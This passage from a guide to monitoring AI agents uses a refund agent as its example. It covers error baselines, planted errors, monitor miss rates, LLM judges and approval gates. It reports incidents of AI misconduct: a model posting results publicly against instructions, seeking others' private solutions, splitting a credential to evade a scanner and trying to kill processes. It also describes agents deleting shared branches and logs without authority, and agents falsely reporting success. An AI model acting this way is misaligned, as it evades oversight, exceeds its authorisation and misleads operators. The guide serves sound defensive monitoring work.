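| Cases checked | Upper limit if all are correct | Wrong decisions a day at that limit | Chance of seeing no error at a true rate of 0.5% | Cost of review |
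|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 61% | $125 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 22% | $375 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 | 5% | $750 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | Below one in a million | $3,750 |

Seeing one error is still not enough for a baseline. If the shop checks 6,000 cases and the true rate is 0.5%, it should expect 30 errors, but chance will usually put the count between about 19 and 41, which gives a measured rate between 0.3% and 0.7%. Checking that many cases costs $7,500, or 60% of the cost of having people review every refund for a single day, so skipping the check would be hard to justify.

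The rule of three gives an upper limit, and people misuse it when they treat that limit as the expected rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations. A shop that budgeted for the 1% limit after 300 clean trials would plan for losses of $6,000 a day, when the true figure is probably much lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such limits compounds the pessimism, and that the rule can lead to incoherent comparisons between options. The rule is better suited to deciding whether to launch an agent than to choosing between two agents.

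The calculation also assumes that the trial cases resemble real use. Only about three in 300 random requests are for more than $500. Three correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% on large refunds, so the clean result is almost no evidence about the refunds that could cost the most. The shop can fix this by collecting 300 large requests, which takes three days. The cases also need to be independent, because 300 complaints about the same faulty toaster are closer to one case than to 300. If the shop changes the agent after an error, it needs new cases, since the agent may now pass the case it got wrong but fail similar ones.

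The baseline should also include the measures CNCF suggests watching, which are the cost of each session, identical tool calls in a row, tool failures and the time that approvals take. CNCF recommends an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average. This catches a sudden jump but can miss a slow increase, because the average rises too. The shop should therefore also keep the figures from before launch and record which versions of the agent and model produced them.

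### Planting known errors

A monitor reports only what it flags, so its output cannot show what it misses. Suppose a monitor catches 40 of the refund agent's 50 daily errors and has a false alarm rate of 1%. The other ten errors are among the about 9,860 decisions it did not flag that day, and finding them by hand would cost more than $12,000.

Planting errors takes far less work. The shop puts, say, 100 wrong refunds into traces from the no-effects trial, keeps a list of them where the monitor can't read it, and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 80, its miss rate is about 20%, with a plausible range of roughly 13% to 29%. The share of harmless cases it flags in the same trial is its false alarm rate. The rule of three applies here too. A monitor that catches all of 30 planted errors may still have a miss rate of up to about 10%.

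The measured miss rate can be misleading if the mix of planted errors differs from the mix of real ones. Suppose half of the 100 planted errors are duplicate payments, all of which the monitor catches, and half are undeserved refunds, of which it catches 30. Its overall miss rate is 20%. But if undeserved refunds make up 80% of the agent's real errors, the monitor will miss 32% of all real errors, or 16 a day instead of ten. The shop should measure each kind of failure separately and weight the results by how common each kind is in the baseline.

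People also tend to plant errors they know how to recognise, which makes the monitor look better than it is. Real mistakes from the trial and from the staff's past work make better tests. The shop can also break a tool on purpose, as Kaynar and colleagues did, and check whether the monitor detects what the agent does next.

At least one planted error should be severe enough to set off an alert, so the shop can measure how long the monitoring owner takes to respond. The shop can also use planted errors to measure how often human reviewers miss errors, and can repeat the test after launch.

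### Written conditions for a staged release

The refund agent might start with 5% of requests, or 500 a day. The shop should choose them at random, because an error rate measured only on easy cases will not hold for the rest. People can check all 500 decisions after payment, at a cost of $625 a day. When the agent takes on more requests, they can keep checking a random 500 a day at the same cost.

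The shop writes down its conditions for launch before it sees any results. Otherwise a team that has promised a launch date may find reasons to accept whatever error rate it gets.

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Widen to 25%, and later to 100% | After 12 days at the current share: fewer than 45 errors among 6,000 checked decisions, no critical failure, and monitors that still catch at least 80% of planted errors |
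| Pause, and send new requests to staff | Eight or more errors among one day's 500 checks, missing traces, or an unannounced change of model |
| Withdraw, and revoke the agent's access | Any critical failure, or a second pause for the same cause |

At the baseline error rate of 0.5%, the reviewers should find two or three errors among 500 decisions. They would find eight or more by chance on only about one day in 240, so the pause rule will rarely stop an agent that is performing at its baseline rate. If the true rate were 5%, the shop would almost certainly pause the agent on the first day. If the rate only doubled to 1%, the daily rule would miss the increase on most days. The total over 12 days would make it easier to detect, because the reviewers would expect 60 errors instead of 30.

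No stage can rule out rare critical failures. After 6,000 decisions without one, the rate could still be as high as 0.05% by the rule of three, which is five a day at full volume. The shop needs to prevent these failures through the design of its tools, for instance with a refund tool that can only return money to the card used for the order.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a limited release that exposed failures tests had missed. The internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored how they used it.

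The model then behaved in ways that none of the existing pre-deployment tests had captured. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed those. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

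In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this during long runs. A new monitor reviewed each session as a whole instead of single actions. It could pause the session and alert the user, who then decided whether to continue. Users also got a better view of what the model had done.

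To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

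OpenAI published no counts, so "considerably more" could mean a modest improvement or a very large one. The severity ratings are also open to question. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A deployer should rate such an action by what it would have done if it had worked. Otherwise, luck will make the deployer's safeguards look better than they are.

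A replay may also fail to reproduce the model's earlier behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges, partly because the model's actions vary at random and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay without incident might therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model did nothing wrong this time. The refund shop can separate these possibilities by running two tests. It can feed the old trace to the monitor to test it on exactly the same actions, and it can run the agent again on the old case to see whether the agent still makes the mistake. It should run the agent many times, for the same reasons that 300 clean trials are inconclusive.

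On the day this account appeared, OpenAI concluded that agents in a test without the usual safeguards had probably attacked Hugging Face. Carefully staging one use of a model offers little protection if the same company runs agents elsewhere without the same care.

### Why neither testing nor real use is enough

A slow release is still useful after a shop has tested its agent on 6,000 real requests, because some behaviour appears only when the agent's actions have consequences. In a trial without effects, nobody can profit from deceiving the agent, so nobody learns which story gets a refund. After launch, customers who find a phrase that works may repeat it and share it. OpenAI argues more generally that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The company has a commercial interest in releasing models early and learning from use, but its own episode is a clear example of tests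 that missed something important. A slow release is harder to justify for ordinary errors on ordinary requests alone, because the shop has already measured their rate about as precisely as it needs to, and every further week of staff decisions costs money.

Even if tests are artificial, real use won't reliably reveal a refund agent's mistakes, because customers report some kinds more than others. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will often complain, while one who receives $60 too much will usually keep quiet. A shop that learns only from complaints will therefore think the agent is too strict. If it then loosens the policy, it will get fewer complaints but give more undeserved refunds, and it will probably count the change as a success.

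## Detecting errors while the agent is running

During the trial, the shop could compare each of the refund agent's decisions with one its staff had made. Once the agent decides alone, there is no staff decision to compare with, so the shop has to find errors in other ways. The table below starts with methods that can check narrow conditions with near certainty. Methods further down can find more kinds of error but depend more on judgment.

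| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Usual time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the agent's report with the ledger | Refunds announced but never paid, paid twice or paid to the wrong account | Undeserved refunds, wrongful refusals | Seconds to a day |
| Fixed rules and limits | Breaches of conditions the shop has written down | Anything nobody foresaw | Milliseconds |
| Changes in cost, repeated calls, refusals and overrides | Loops, outages and shifts that affect many cases | Single wrong decisions | Minutes to days |
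| A model that reads traces | Decisions that conflict with the policy or the conversation | Errors that look plausible | Seconds per trace |
| People reading a random sample | Any kind of error a reader can recognise | Errors in the many cases nobody reads | Days |
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice and dislike | Mistakes in the customer's favour | Days to weeks |

### Comparing the agent's report with the record

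A simple program can check whether each refund went out exactly once and to the right person. For every message in which the agent announces a refund, the program looks for a matching payment in the ledger. For every payment, it checks that there is one matching order and one refund call, and that the money went back to the card that paid for the order. The second check is needed because an agent that pays a refund without announcing it leaves no message to check.

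The check should run after the ledger has had time to update. If the ledger takes ten minutes to update, a check after one minute will report every refund as missing. The check should also run before the day's bank transfers leave, while the shop can still stop a wrong one.

The comparison can't detect refunds that customers didn't deserve. If these make up 80% of the 50 daily errors, as in the earlier example of planted errors, the comparison will find at most ten errors a day.

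When the shop can't check a ledger, the trace alone can still reveal some false reports. Besides the customer-service runs described earlier, Advani examined 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The agent recorded success in 76% of these runs, typically after making many requests for information but no call that changed anything. The agents used older models, so the percentage may not hold for current ones, but the pattern suggests a simple rule. The shop should raise an alert if the agent announces an action and the trace contains no call that could have performed it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a related mismatch, in which an agent says it excluded trial accounts although its database query included them.

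The checking program needs its own access to the ledger, because the agent's tools may return wrong data without reporting an error. It also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed search. In the assistant system Wu documents, diagnostic programs returned nothing because they lacked permission to read parts of the computer, and the operators took this as normal for weeks. If the shop's program loses access to the ledger, it should raise an alert instead of reporting zero mismatches.

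### Fixed rules and limits

A rule might cap refunds on an order at what the customer paid, or limit the agent to 20 tool calls per case. Software can check such rules on every case in milliseconds. For runaway loops, CNCF recommends hard limits ahead of alerts, because a tight loop can exhaust a budget in seconds, before anyone reads the alert.

Who receives the warning also matters, because an agent may report suspect data despite being warned. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned well-formed but wrong data. Without protection, the agents gave wrong answers in 74% of runs. Attaching a warning to suspect data, or having a language model rate it, barely changed that rate. The agents still reported the suspect number in 64% of runs with a warning and in 77% of runs that the rating model had flagged.

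Withholding the suspect value cut wrong answers to 1.7%, but the agents then gave no answer instead of a correct one. A short instruction allowing agents to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70% to 18%, but the result ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. If a rule finds a suspicious order record, the shop should therefore withhold the record from the agent and pass the case to staff.

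Rules only cover failures that somebody has thought of. Wu reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from security-focused programming tasks and found 170 silent failures, in which passing tests hid security problems.

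A rule can also stop working without anyone noticing. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run no code for months and had reported success every time. The operators discovered the fault only when they broke a new rule on purpose and received no alert. The shop can test its own rules the same way, by deliberately breaking each one in a test copy.

### Changes in cost, repetition, refusals and overrides

Some measurements need no judgment about individual cases, so the shop can take them on all 10,000 daily requests. Suppose the agent normally refuses 20% of requests, or 2,000 a day. If the cases are independent, the total will stay within about 80 of that number on 19 days out of 20. A rise to 22%, or 2,200 refusals, would stand out on the first day. Staff would then know to read some recent refusals to see whether the agent was at fault or the requests had changed, perhaps after a sale.

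CNCF reports from experience that a sudden jump in cost almost always indicates a bug, such as a loop or a conversation history that keeps growing.

An override happens when a person changes the agent's decision. A rise in overrides suggests that the agent has got worse, but a fall is harder to interpret, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. A second reviewer can find out which by deciding some of the accepted cases again.

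None of these signals is likely to reveal a single undeserved refund, which takes about as many steps and costs about as much as a correct one. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size and structure of a run can be used to predict that it will fail. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 660 simulated customer-service runs, no detector reached 0.7, whether it was given the first quarter of a run or all of it. On 376 programming runs, several scored above 0.8 once the run was complete, but failed runs in that set tended to be shorter.

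### A model that reads the trace

Finding undeserved refunds requires comparing each decision with the policy and the conversation. A language model can do this for every case. Researchers call such a model a judge, and their results so far give reasons for caution.

Advani asked five judges to separate false claims of success from real successes in customer-service runs. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had done the work. A much simpler program, trained on the words that appear in failed and successful runs, reached 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the simple program found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. The program took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

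Newer judges may do better than the five in this test, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simple program's score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline cases and tested it on retail cases, or the reverse, though adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome recovered most of the loss. At the 10% setting, half of its alerts were real, but false claims made up 7% of the runs in question. If the shop's 50 daily errors were all of this type, the same program would produce about 36 real alerts and 530 false ones. The ledger comparison finds these errors far more easily, so the shop should save the judge for questions the ledger can't answer.

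A judge can also record an error that never reaches a person. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an ordering agent that a Singapore coffee brand uses. In one batch of 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automatic quality gate flagged none. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the cart or order confirmation under brand voice. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions, so these scores had no effect on it.

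Part of the fix is to give the judge's form a box for every failure on the shop's list and have each box send an alert to a named recipient. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the 125 notes were right. If many were wrong, sending an alert for every note would have given the staff too many false alerts to handle.

The shop therefore has to measure both kinds of mistake before it trusts a judge. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how a catch rate can mislead. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs and gave a small judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. These faults had not changed the reply, so the judge read the same text as in the correct runs and could not detect them. It flagged the correct runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate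 on the correct originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies.

The shop's measurements of its judge also go out of date. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads and cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. A new version of the refund agent may write or fail differently, so the shop should measure its judge again after each update.

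### How many alerts are real

Suppose the shop has a monitor that catches 90% of errors with a 2% false alarm rate. It flags 45 of 50 errors and 199 of 9,950 harmless decisions. Only 18% of those 244 alerts are actual errors, even though both rates sound good.

The shop can run these alerts through a second check, such as a slower model with access to the order history. Suppose that after both checks, 80% of errors still lead to an alert and the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%.

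| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts a day | 45 | 40 |
| False alerts a day | 199 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 18% | 67% |
| Errors missed a day | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of reviewing every alert | $305 | $75 |

The two-check system isn't clearly cheaper, even though it looks much better. It saves $230 a day in review but misses five more errors, which cost $300 if the shop could otherwise have recovered the money. One check may be the better choice for a queue that staff work through during the day. The second check is worth far more if an alert wakes somebody at night, because people who get four false alerts for every real one will probably stop responding quickly.

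The calculation for two checks assumes that the second model catches mistakes the first one makes, but two copies of the same model reading the same text may well share blind spots. Multiplying their separate rates could therefore be misleading, so the shop should measure the pair together on planted errors.

The share of real alerts also depends on the agent's error rate. If the agent got 5% of decisions wrong, the first monitor would produce 450 real alerts and 190 false ones, so 70% would be real. A monitor that seems wasteful when errors are rare can therefore be very useful during a serious failure.

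### Why whole traces need review

A check that looks at one tool call at a time can approve every step of a run that ends badly. Suppose refunds above $500 need a person's approval, and a customer asks for a $900 refund on three items. The agent declines, the customer asks for each item separately, and the agent pays $300 three times. Each payment is below the limit, matches an item and goes to the right card. The problem is how the calls relate to each other, as it was when OpenAI's long-running model split a credential in two so that a scanner would not recognise it.

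A rule that adds up each customer's refunds over a day would catch the $900 case. For other sequences, a reviewer has to read the conversation. In one of the coffee brand's test conversations, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's confirmation may be polite and correctly formatted, but to judge whether it was safe, a reviewer has to know what was in the cart.

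The cause of a failure can also be far back in the trace. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 long failed runs in which people had marked the earliest step that decided the failure. That step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of the runs it came more than 100 steps before. A reviewer who read only the last few steps would usually miss the cause.

Even a whole trace is sometimes too small a unit to review. A customer who opens three conversations about the same order produces three traces, and each may look correct on its own. The shop should group traces by order and customer before reviewing them.

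Checking individual steps and reviewing the whole trace can each catch errors that the other misses. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and invented them. Both methods caught the invented answer. The step checks also caught a malformed tool call, which the review of the whole run missed, while that review caught the poor search and the agent's failure to adapt after repeated errors.

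### How well models locate errors in traces

Once an operator knows that a run failed, it needs to locate the error to fix the cause. Two data sets from 2025 can be used to measure how well models locate such errors. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), specialists marked every error they found, 841 in total, in 148 traces of agents searching for information or repairing software.

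Later work tried newer models and better methods on these data. *FALAT* (2026) uses the dependencies between steps to guide the search for the failing one. Zhao and colleagues gave the whole run to 11 judges, and then to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and asked each for the decisive step. Madvil and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assess each step of the TRAIL traces separately and added checks on the whole run.

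| Data | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | Best of three methods | Finds the decisive step in 14% of runs |
| Who&When, shorter runs | *FALAT* | 46% |
| Who&When, longer runs | *FALAT* | 29% |
| Who&When, shorter runs | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45–50% |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the best existing method | 13% |
| LongRCA Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a method designed for long runs | 24% |
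| TRAIL, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% for place and type of error together |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 29% for place in information searches, 7% in software repairs |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.4, step by step | 82% and 86% for place |

The newest models identify the decisive step in only about half of the shorter Who&When runs, compared with 12% for random guessing. Results on longer runs are worse. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found low step accuracy in every model family it tested and no consistent gain from larger models.

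The last two rows of the table suggest that the method matters more than the model, since the same GPT-5.4 does several times better when it examines one step at a time. But the size of the gap may be overstated. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their score for place is the share of flagged steps that the annotators had also marked, so it doesn't penalise errors the system missed. They also report that TRAIL's annotators were inconsistent, blaming the same fault sometimes on a tool call and sometimes on the model's request.

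Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 recorded steps, so flagging steps at random would be right about 29% of the time across the whole set. A score of 7% is well below that. GPT-5.4 may have recognised many of the errors but attached them to the wrong steps, which fits the finding that it was much better at naming types of error than at locating them.

Who&When and LongRCA Bench contain only failed runs, so a judge tested on them never has to decide whether anything went wrong. In the shop's daily work, 99.5% of the refund agent's decisions are correct, and a judge that finds the right step in half of known failures could still flag hundreds of correct refunds a day. The shop can use such a judge to suggest where an engineer should start reading, but for everything else it should rely on the miss and false alarm rates it has measured itself.

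### Reading a random sample

During the staged release, people checked 500 random decisions a day. Suppose the shop now checks only 200 a day, which takes ten hours and costs $250. At the baseline error rate of 0.5%, the reviewers will find one error a day on average and none on 37% of days.

The shop needs about 1,600 cases to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. It should expect eight errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. Both counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected count, or about 2.8 and 4.

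The shop wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. It therefore sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above eight:

8 + 1.645 × 2.8 ≈ 12.6

It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, known as 80% power. For that, the threshold has to lie 0.84 standard deviations below 16:

16 − 0.84 × 4 ≈ 12.6

The two thresholds coincide at 1,600 cases, so that number is enough. The shop raises an alarm at 13 or more errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% rather than 5%.

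The shop reads 200 cases a day, so it needs eight days to reach 1,600. If the error rate has doubled, the agent makes 50 extra wrong decisions a day while the reviewers are still counting.

| Random cases read a day | Cost a day | Days to reach 1,600 | Extra wrong refunds by then | Value at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $250 | 8 | 400 | $24,000 |
| 500 | $625 | 3.2 | 160 | $9,600 |
| 1,600 | $2,000 | 1 | 50 | $3,000 |

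The shop has a one-in-five chance of missing the doubling in the first batch and needing another. It would detect larger increases much sooner, and a rise to 5% would be obvious on the first day.

Reading 500 cases instead of 200 costs $375 more a day and saves $14,400 each time the error rate doubles, assuming that no other method detects the increase and that the shop can't recover the money. The larger sample therefore saves more than it costs if the error rate doubles more than about once every 38 days. Doubling that often is unlikely in quiet periods but quite plausible after a change of model or policy, so the shop could read 500 cases a day for the first week after each change and 200 otherwise.

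Some teams will want to check the running total daily instead of waiting for a full batch. Daily checks find large increases sooner but make false alarms more likely. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, which is a range of plausible error rates that remains valid no matter how often the team checks the data.

Human readers miss errors too. In the ordering-agent study, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, with eight in common. They disagreed about eight others, and in seven of those, one annotator had overlooked a real defect. The shop's measured error rate is therefore probably too low. If two people read some of the same cases, the shop could estimate by how much.

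### Why sampling has to continue beside the alerts

CNCF automatically flags unusual sessions and has people review only those. This finds errors efficiently, but a team that did nothing else would never learn which errors the flags miss.

Suppose the agent's errors double while the shop runs the monitor that catches 90%. If the extra errors resemble the old ones, real alerts will rise from 45 to 90 a day, and staff will notice by the next morning. The random sample would have taken eight days to show the increase. But if the extra errors come from a new refund policy that neither the agent nor the monitor handles correctly, those 50 errors may produce no alerts. Staff would still see 45 real alerts a day and have no reason to suspect a problem. The random sample is slower, but it gives every decision the same chance of review, whether or not the monitor flags it.

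The shop can't get around this by calculating the missed errors from the alerts, because it measured the monitor's 90% catch rate on errors it had planted, and the monitor may catch a different share of the errors that occur in real use. If people confirm 45 real alerts, a 90% catch rate gives a total of 45 ÷ 0.9, or 50 errors. If the monitor catches only half of real errors, the total is 90. For the ordering agent, the quality gate flagged nothing in a batch with 23 confirmed defects, so the calculation would give zero errors whatever catch rate the shop used.

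A random sample provides an estimate of how many real errors the monitor catches. Over 30 days the reviewers read 6,000 cases and should find about 30 errors. If the monitor catches 90% of real errors, it will have flagged about 27 of them. If it has flagged only 15, the shop's planted errors were too easy to catch. The reviewers must not know which cases the monitor flagged, or they will look harder at those.

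The shop can check some kinds of refunds more often than others, provided that it knows each refund's chance of selection. Reviewers could read 50 of the day's 100 refunds above $500 and 150 of the remaining 9,900. When the shop estimates total errors, each error found among the large refunds then counts as two, because reviewers read half of them, and each error among the rest counts as 66. The shop learns much more about its most expensive decisions, but its estimate for the others is less precise because each error found there now carries more weight.

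### Complaints

Complaints are slow because the customer first has to notice that something is wrong. Someone who has been promised a refund may wait a week for the money to arrive before writing to the shop, while the ledger comparison could have found the missing payment the same day. The advantage of complaints over every automatic method is that they don't depend on the shop's traces, rules or models. A fault in the recording software can hide an error from all of those, but the customer can still notice that the money hasn't arrived.

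When a complaint is justified, the shop can also look up the trace, work out which method should have caught the error, and add the case to the set it uses to test its monitor. Several complaints in a row about errors that no monitor flagged are a strong reason to enlarge the random sample.

The shop can also review the agent's work as a customer would, without waiting for anyone to write in. The silent failures in Wu's system lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Its operator now spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's messages as an ordinary user, and may not program during that time. According to Wu, the operator has continued to find more problems this way than the automated checks have, although the system serves a single person who knows what the messages should contain. At the refund shop, the best reader might be someone from customer service who has handled refunds by hand.

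## Choosing which actions wait for a person

Ledger checks, random samples and complaints usually reveal a wrong refund after the shop has paid it. An approval gate can stop the payment beforehand, but it also delays customers whose requests were fine, and someone has to staff it. Holding all 10,000 requests a day would be impractical, so the shop needs a way to pick the ones worth holding.

### Four questions about each action

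The shop can sort its agent's actions by asking whether it can undo the action, how many people or systems the action affects, how much harm an error would do, and whether someone entitled to authorise this exact action did so.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Cost of an error | Who authorised it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | Nothing to undo | One customer | Very low | The shop's instructions | No gate |
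| Refunding $60 to the card that paid | Sometimes | One customer | Up to $60 | The refund policy | Review afterwards |
| Refunding $900 to the card that paid | Sometimes | One customer | Up to $900 | The refund policy | A person approves the call |
| Refunding to a different account | Rarely | One customer, perhaps a thief | The whole refund | Nobody | The tool can't do it |
| Writing to all buyers of a faulty toaster | No | Hundreds of customers | Hundreds of wrong promises | The shop, if it asked for the mailing | A person approves the text and the list |

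*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out an agent that handles customer records and money. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, the agencies also want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting systems and deleting critical records. They want the same approval for any request to delete logs, which makes sense because the logs may be the only evidence of earlier errors.

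Irreversibility alone is a poor test for the refund agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. But the refund agent emails a customer in nearly every case, so a rule that held every irreversible action for approval would hold nearly every case. The shop can also make some actions reversible instead of holding them, for example by sending the day's transfers in one batch at six o'clock or moving deleted records to a folder that it empties after a month.

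Authorisation is easy to misjudge because an action can serve the user's goal even if the user never asked for it. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's automatic reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It is meant to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

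A customer can ask a refund agent for a refund, but the agent should issue one only if the shop's policy allows it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give an example of an agent that fails to separate a request from authorisation. Someone outside the IT department asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

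The shop should decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that the agencies want system designers to make that decision, not the agent. If the agent decided, it could mistake a shared database for a test copy and delete it without requesting approval.

### When a review pays for itself

The shop can calculate whether the cost of an error justifies a review. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss the shop could not recover if the wrong action went through, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the shop pays *c*, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*). The review is worth its price if

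*p* × *L* > *c* + *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

For the refund agent, *p* is 0.5% and *c* is $1.25. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the two sides are equal at

*L* = $1.25 ÷ (0.005 × 0.5) = $500

The $500 is also the average cost of catching one error. One request in 200 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so catching one takes an average of 400 reviews, which cost $500. That is far too much to spend on preventing a $60 mistake but worth spending to prevent a $900 one.

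Reviewing only the 100 requests a day above $500, which are 1% of the total, takes five hours and costs $125. Reviewing every request would take 500 hours. If those 100 requests average $800 and the shop can't recover wrong payments, the reviews prevent an average of $200 in losses a day.

That gain depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. In a test that Anthropic reported, people caught a dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If the shop's reviewers did no better, the threshold would rise to about $1,840, and the gate at $500 would cost $125 a day and prevent $54 of losses. Refund clerks may do better or worse than the people in that test, so the shop should measure their catch rate with planted errors. Real errors are too rare for this, since the 100 requests held each day include only about one wrong refund every two days.

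The threshold moves with the other figures too.

| Situation | Smallest refund worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $500 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% of errors | About $1,840 |
| The evidence is spread over three systems, so a review takes nine minutes | $1,500 |
| The shop recovers half of the money it pays out wrongly | $1,000 |
| The request has a warning sign that raises the chance of error to 5% | $50 |

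The last row shows why the shop shouldn't choose by amount alone. An $80 refund may need a review if it is the customer's third this month, while a $600 refund for a parcel the carrier has confirmed as lost may not need one. The shop also needs to measure how often the agent errs in each group, because the 0.5% is an average over all requests and the agent may do much worse on large ones.

### What the rule leaves out

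The calculation includes the reviewer's time but not the customer's wait. A few hours' delay matters little for a refund that takes days to reach the bank, but it matters more when waiting does harm. If the agent notices that somebody is using a stolen card, it should stop the order at once and let a person review the decision afterwards.

Reviewers also reject some valid requests. If they refuse 1% of valid refunds, and each mistake costs the shop $30 in complaints and lost goodwill, that adds about 30 cents to the cost of a review and raises the threshold from $500 to about $620.

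A more serious gap is that *L* includes only the shop's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money they had a right to, possibly a legal right, but the shop keeps that money, so the rule never triggers a review. The shop could have a person confirm refusals above a certain amount, or give every customer an easy way to reach one. Some harms, such as sending a customer's address to a violent former partner, can't be sensibly priced, and the shop should design its tools to prevent them instead of trying to estimate *L*.

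The rule also applies to each action separately, although small errors add up. If the 100 large requests average $800, the others total $520,000 a day. An error rate of 0.5% would misdirect $2,600 of that each day, or about $950,000 a year. Holding these refunds one by one would still cost more than it saved. But many of the errors may have the same cause, such as a badly worded clause in the policy, and correcting the clause would prevent all of them. A person should approve every change to the agent's instructions or refund policy, since one change can affect thousands of payments. The payment service can also hold any refund that brings a customer's total for the day above $500.

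### Where to put the gate

A person can approve the agent's plan, a single action or the finished work, or can review the work after it has taken effect.

| Position | What the person judges | Suits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The intended steps | Long tasks where the agent may have misunderstood the goal | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Single action | One call with its exact details | Rare actions that are costly or hard to undo | Harm that arises from several harmless-looking calls |
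| Release of finished work | The result, before it takes effect | Drafts, code and batches that can wait | Side effects that occurred along the way |
| Review afterwards | What happened | Frequent, cheap actions that the shop can correct | Harm that the shop can't undo |

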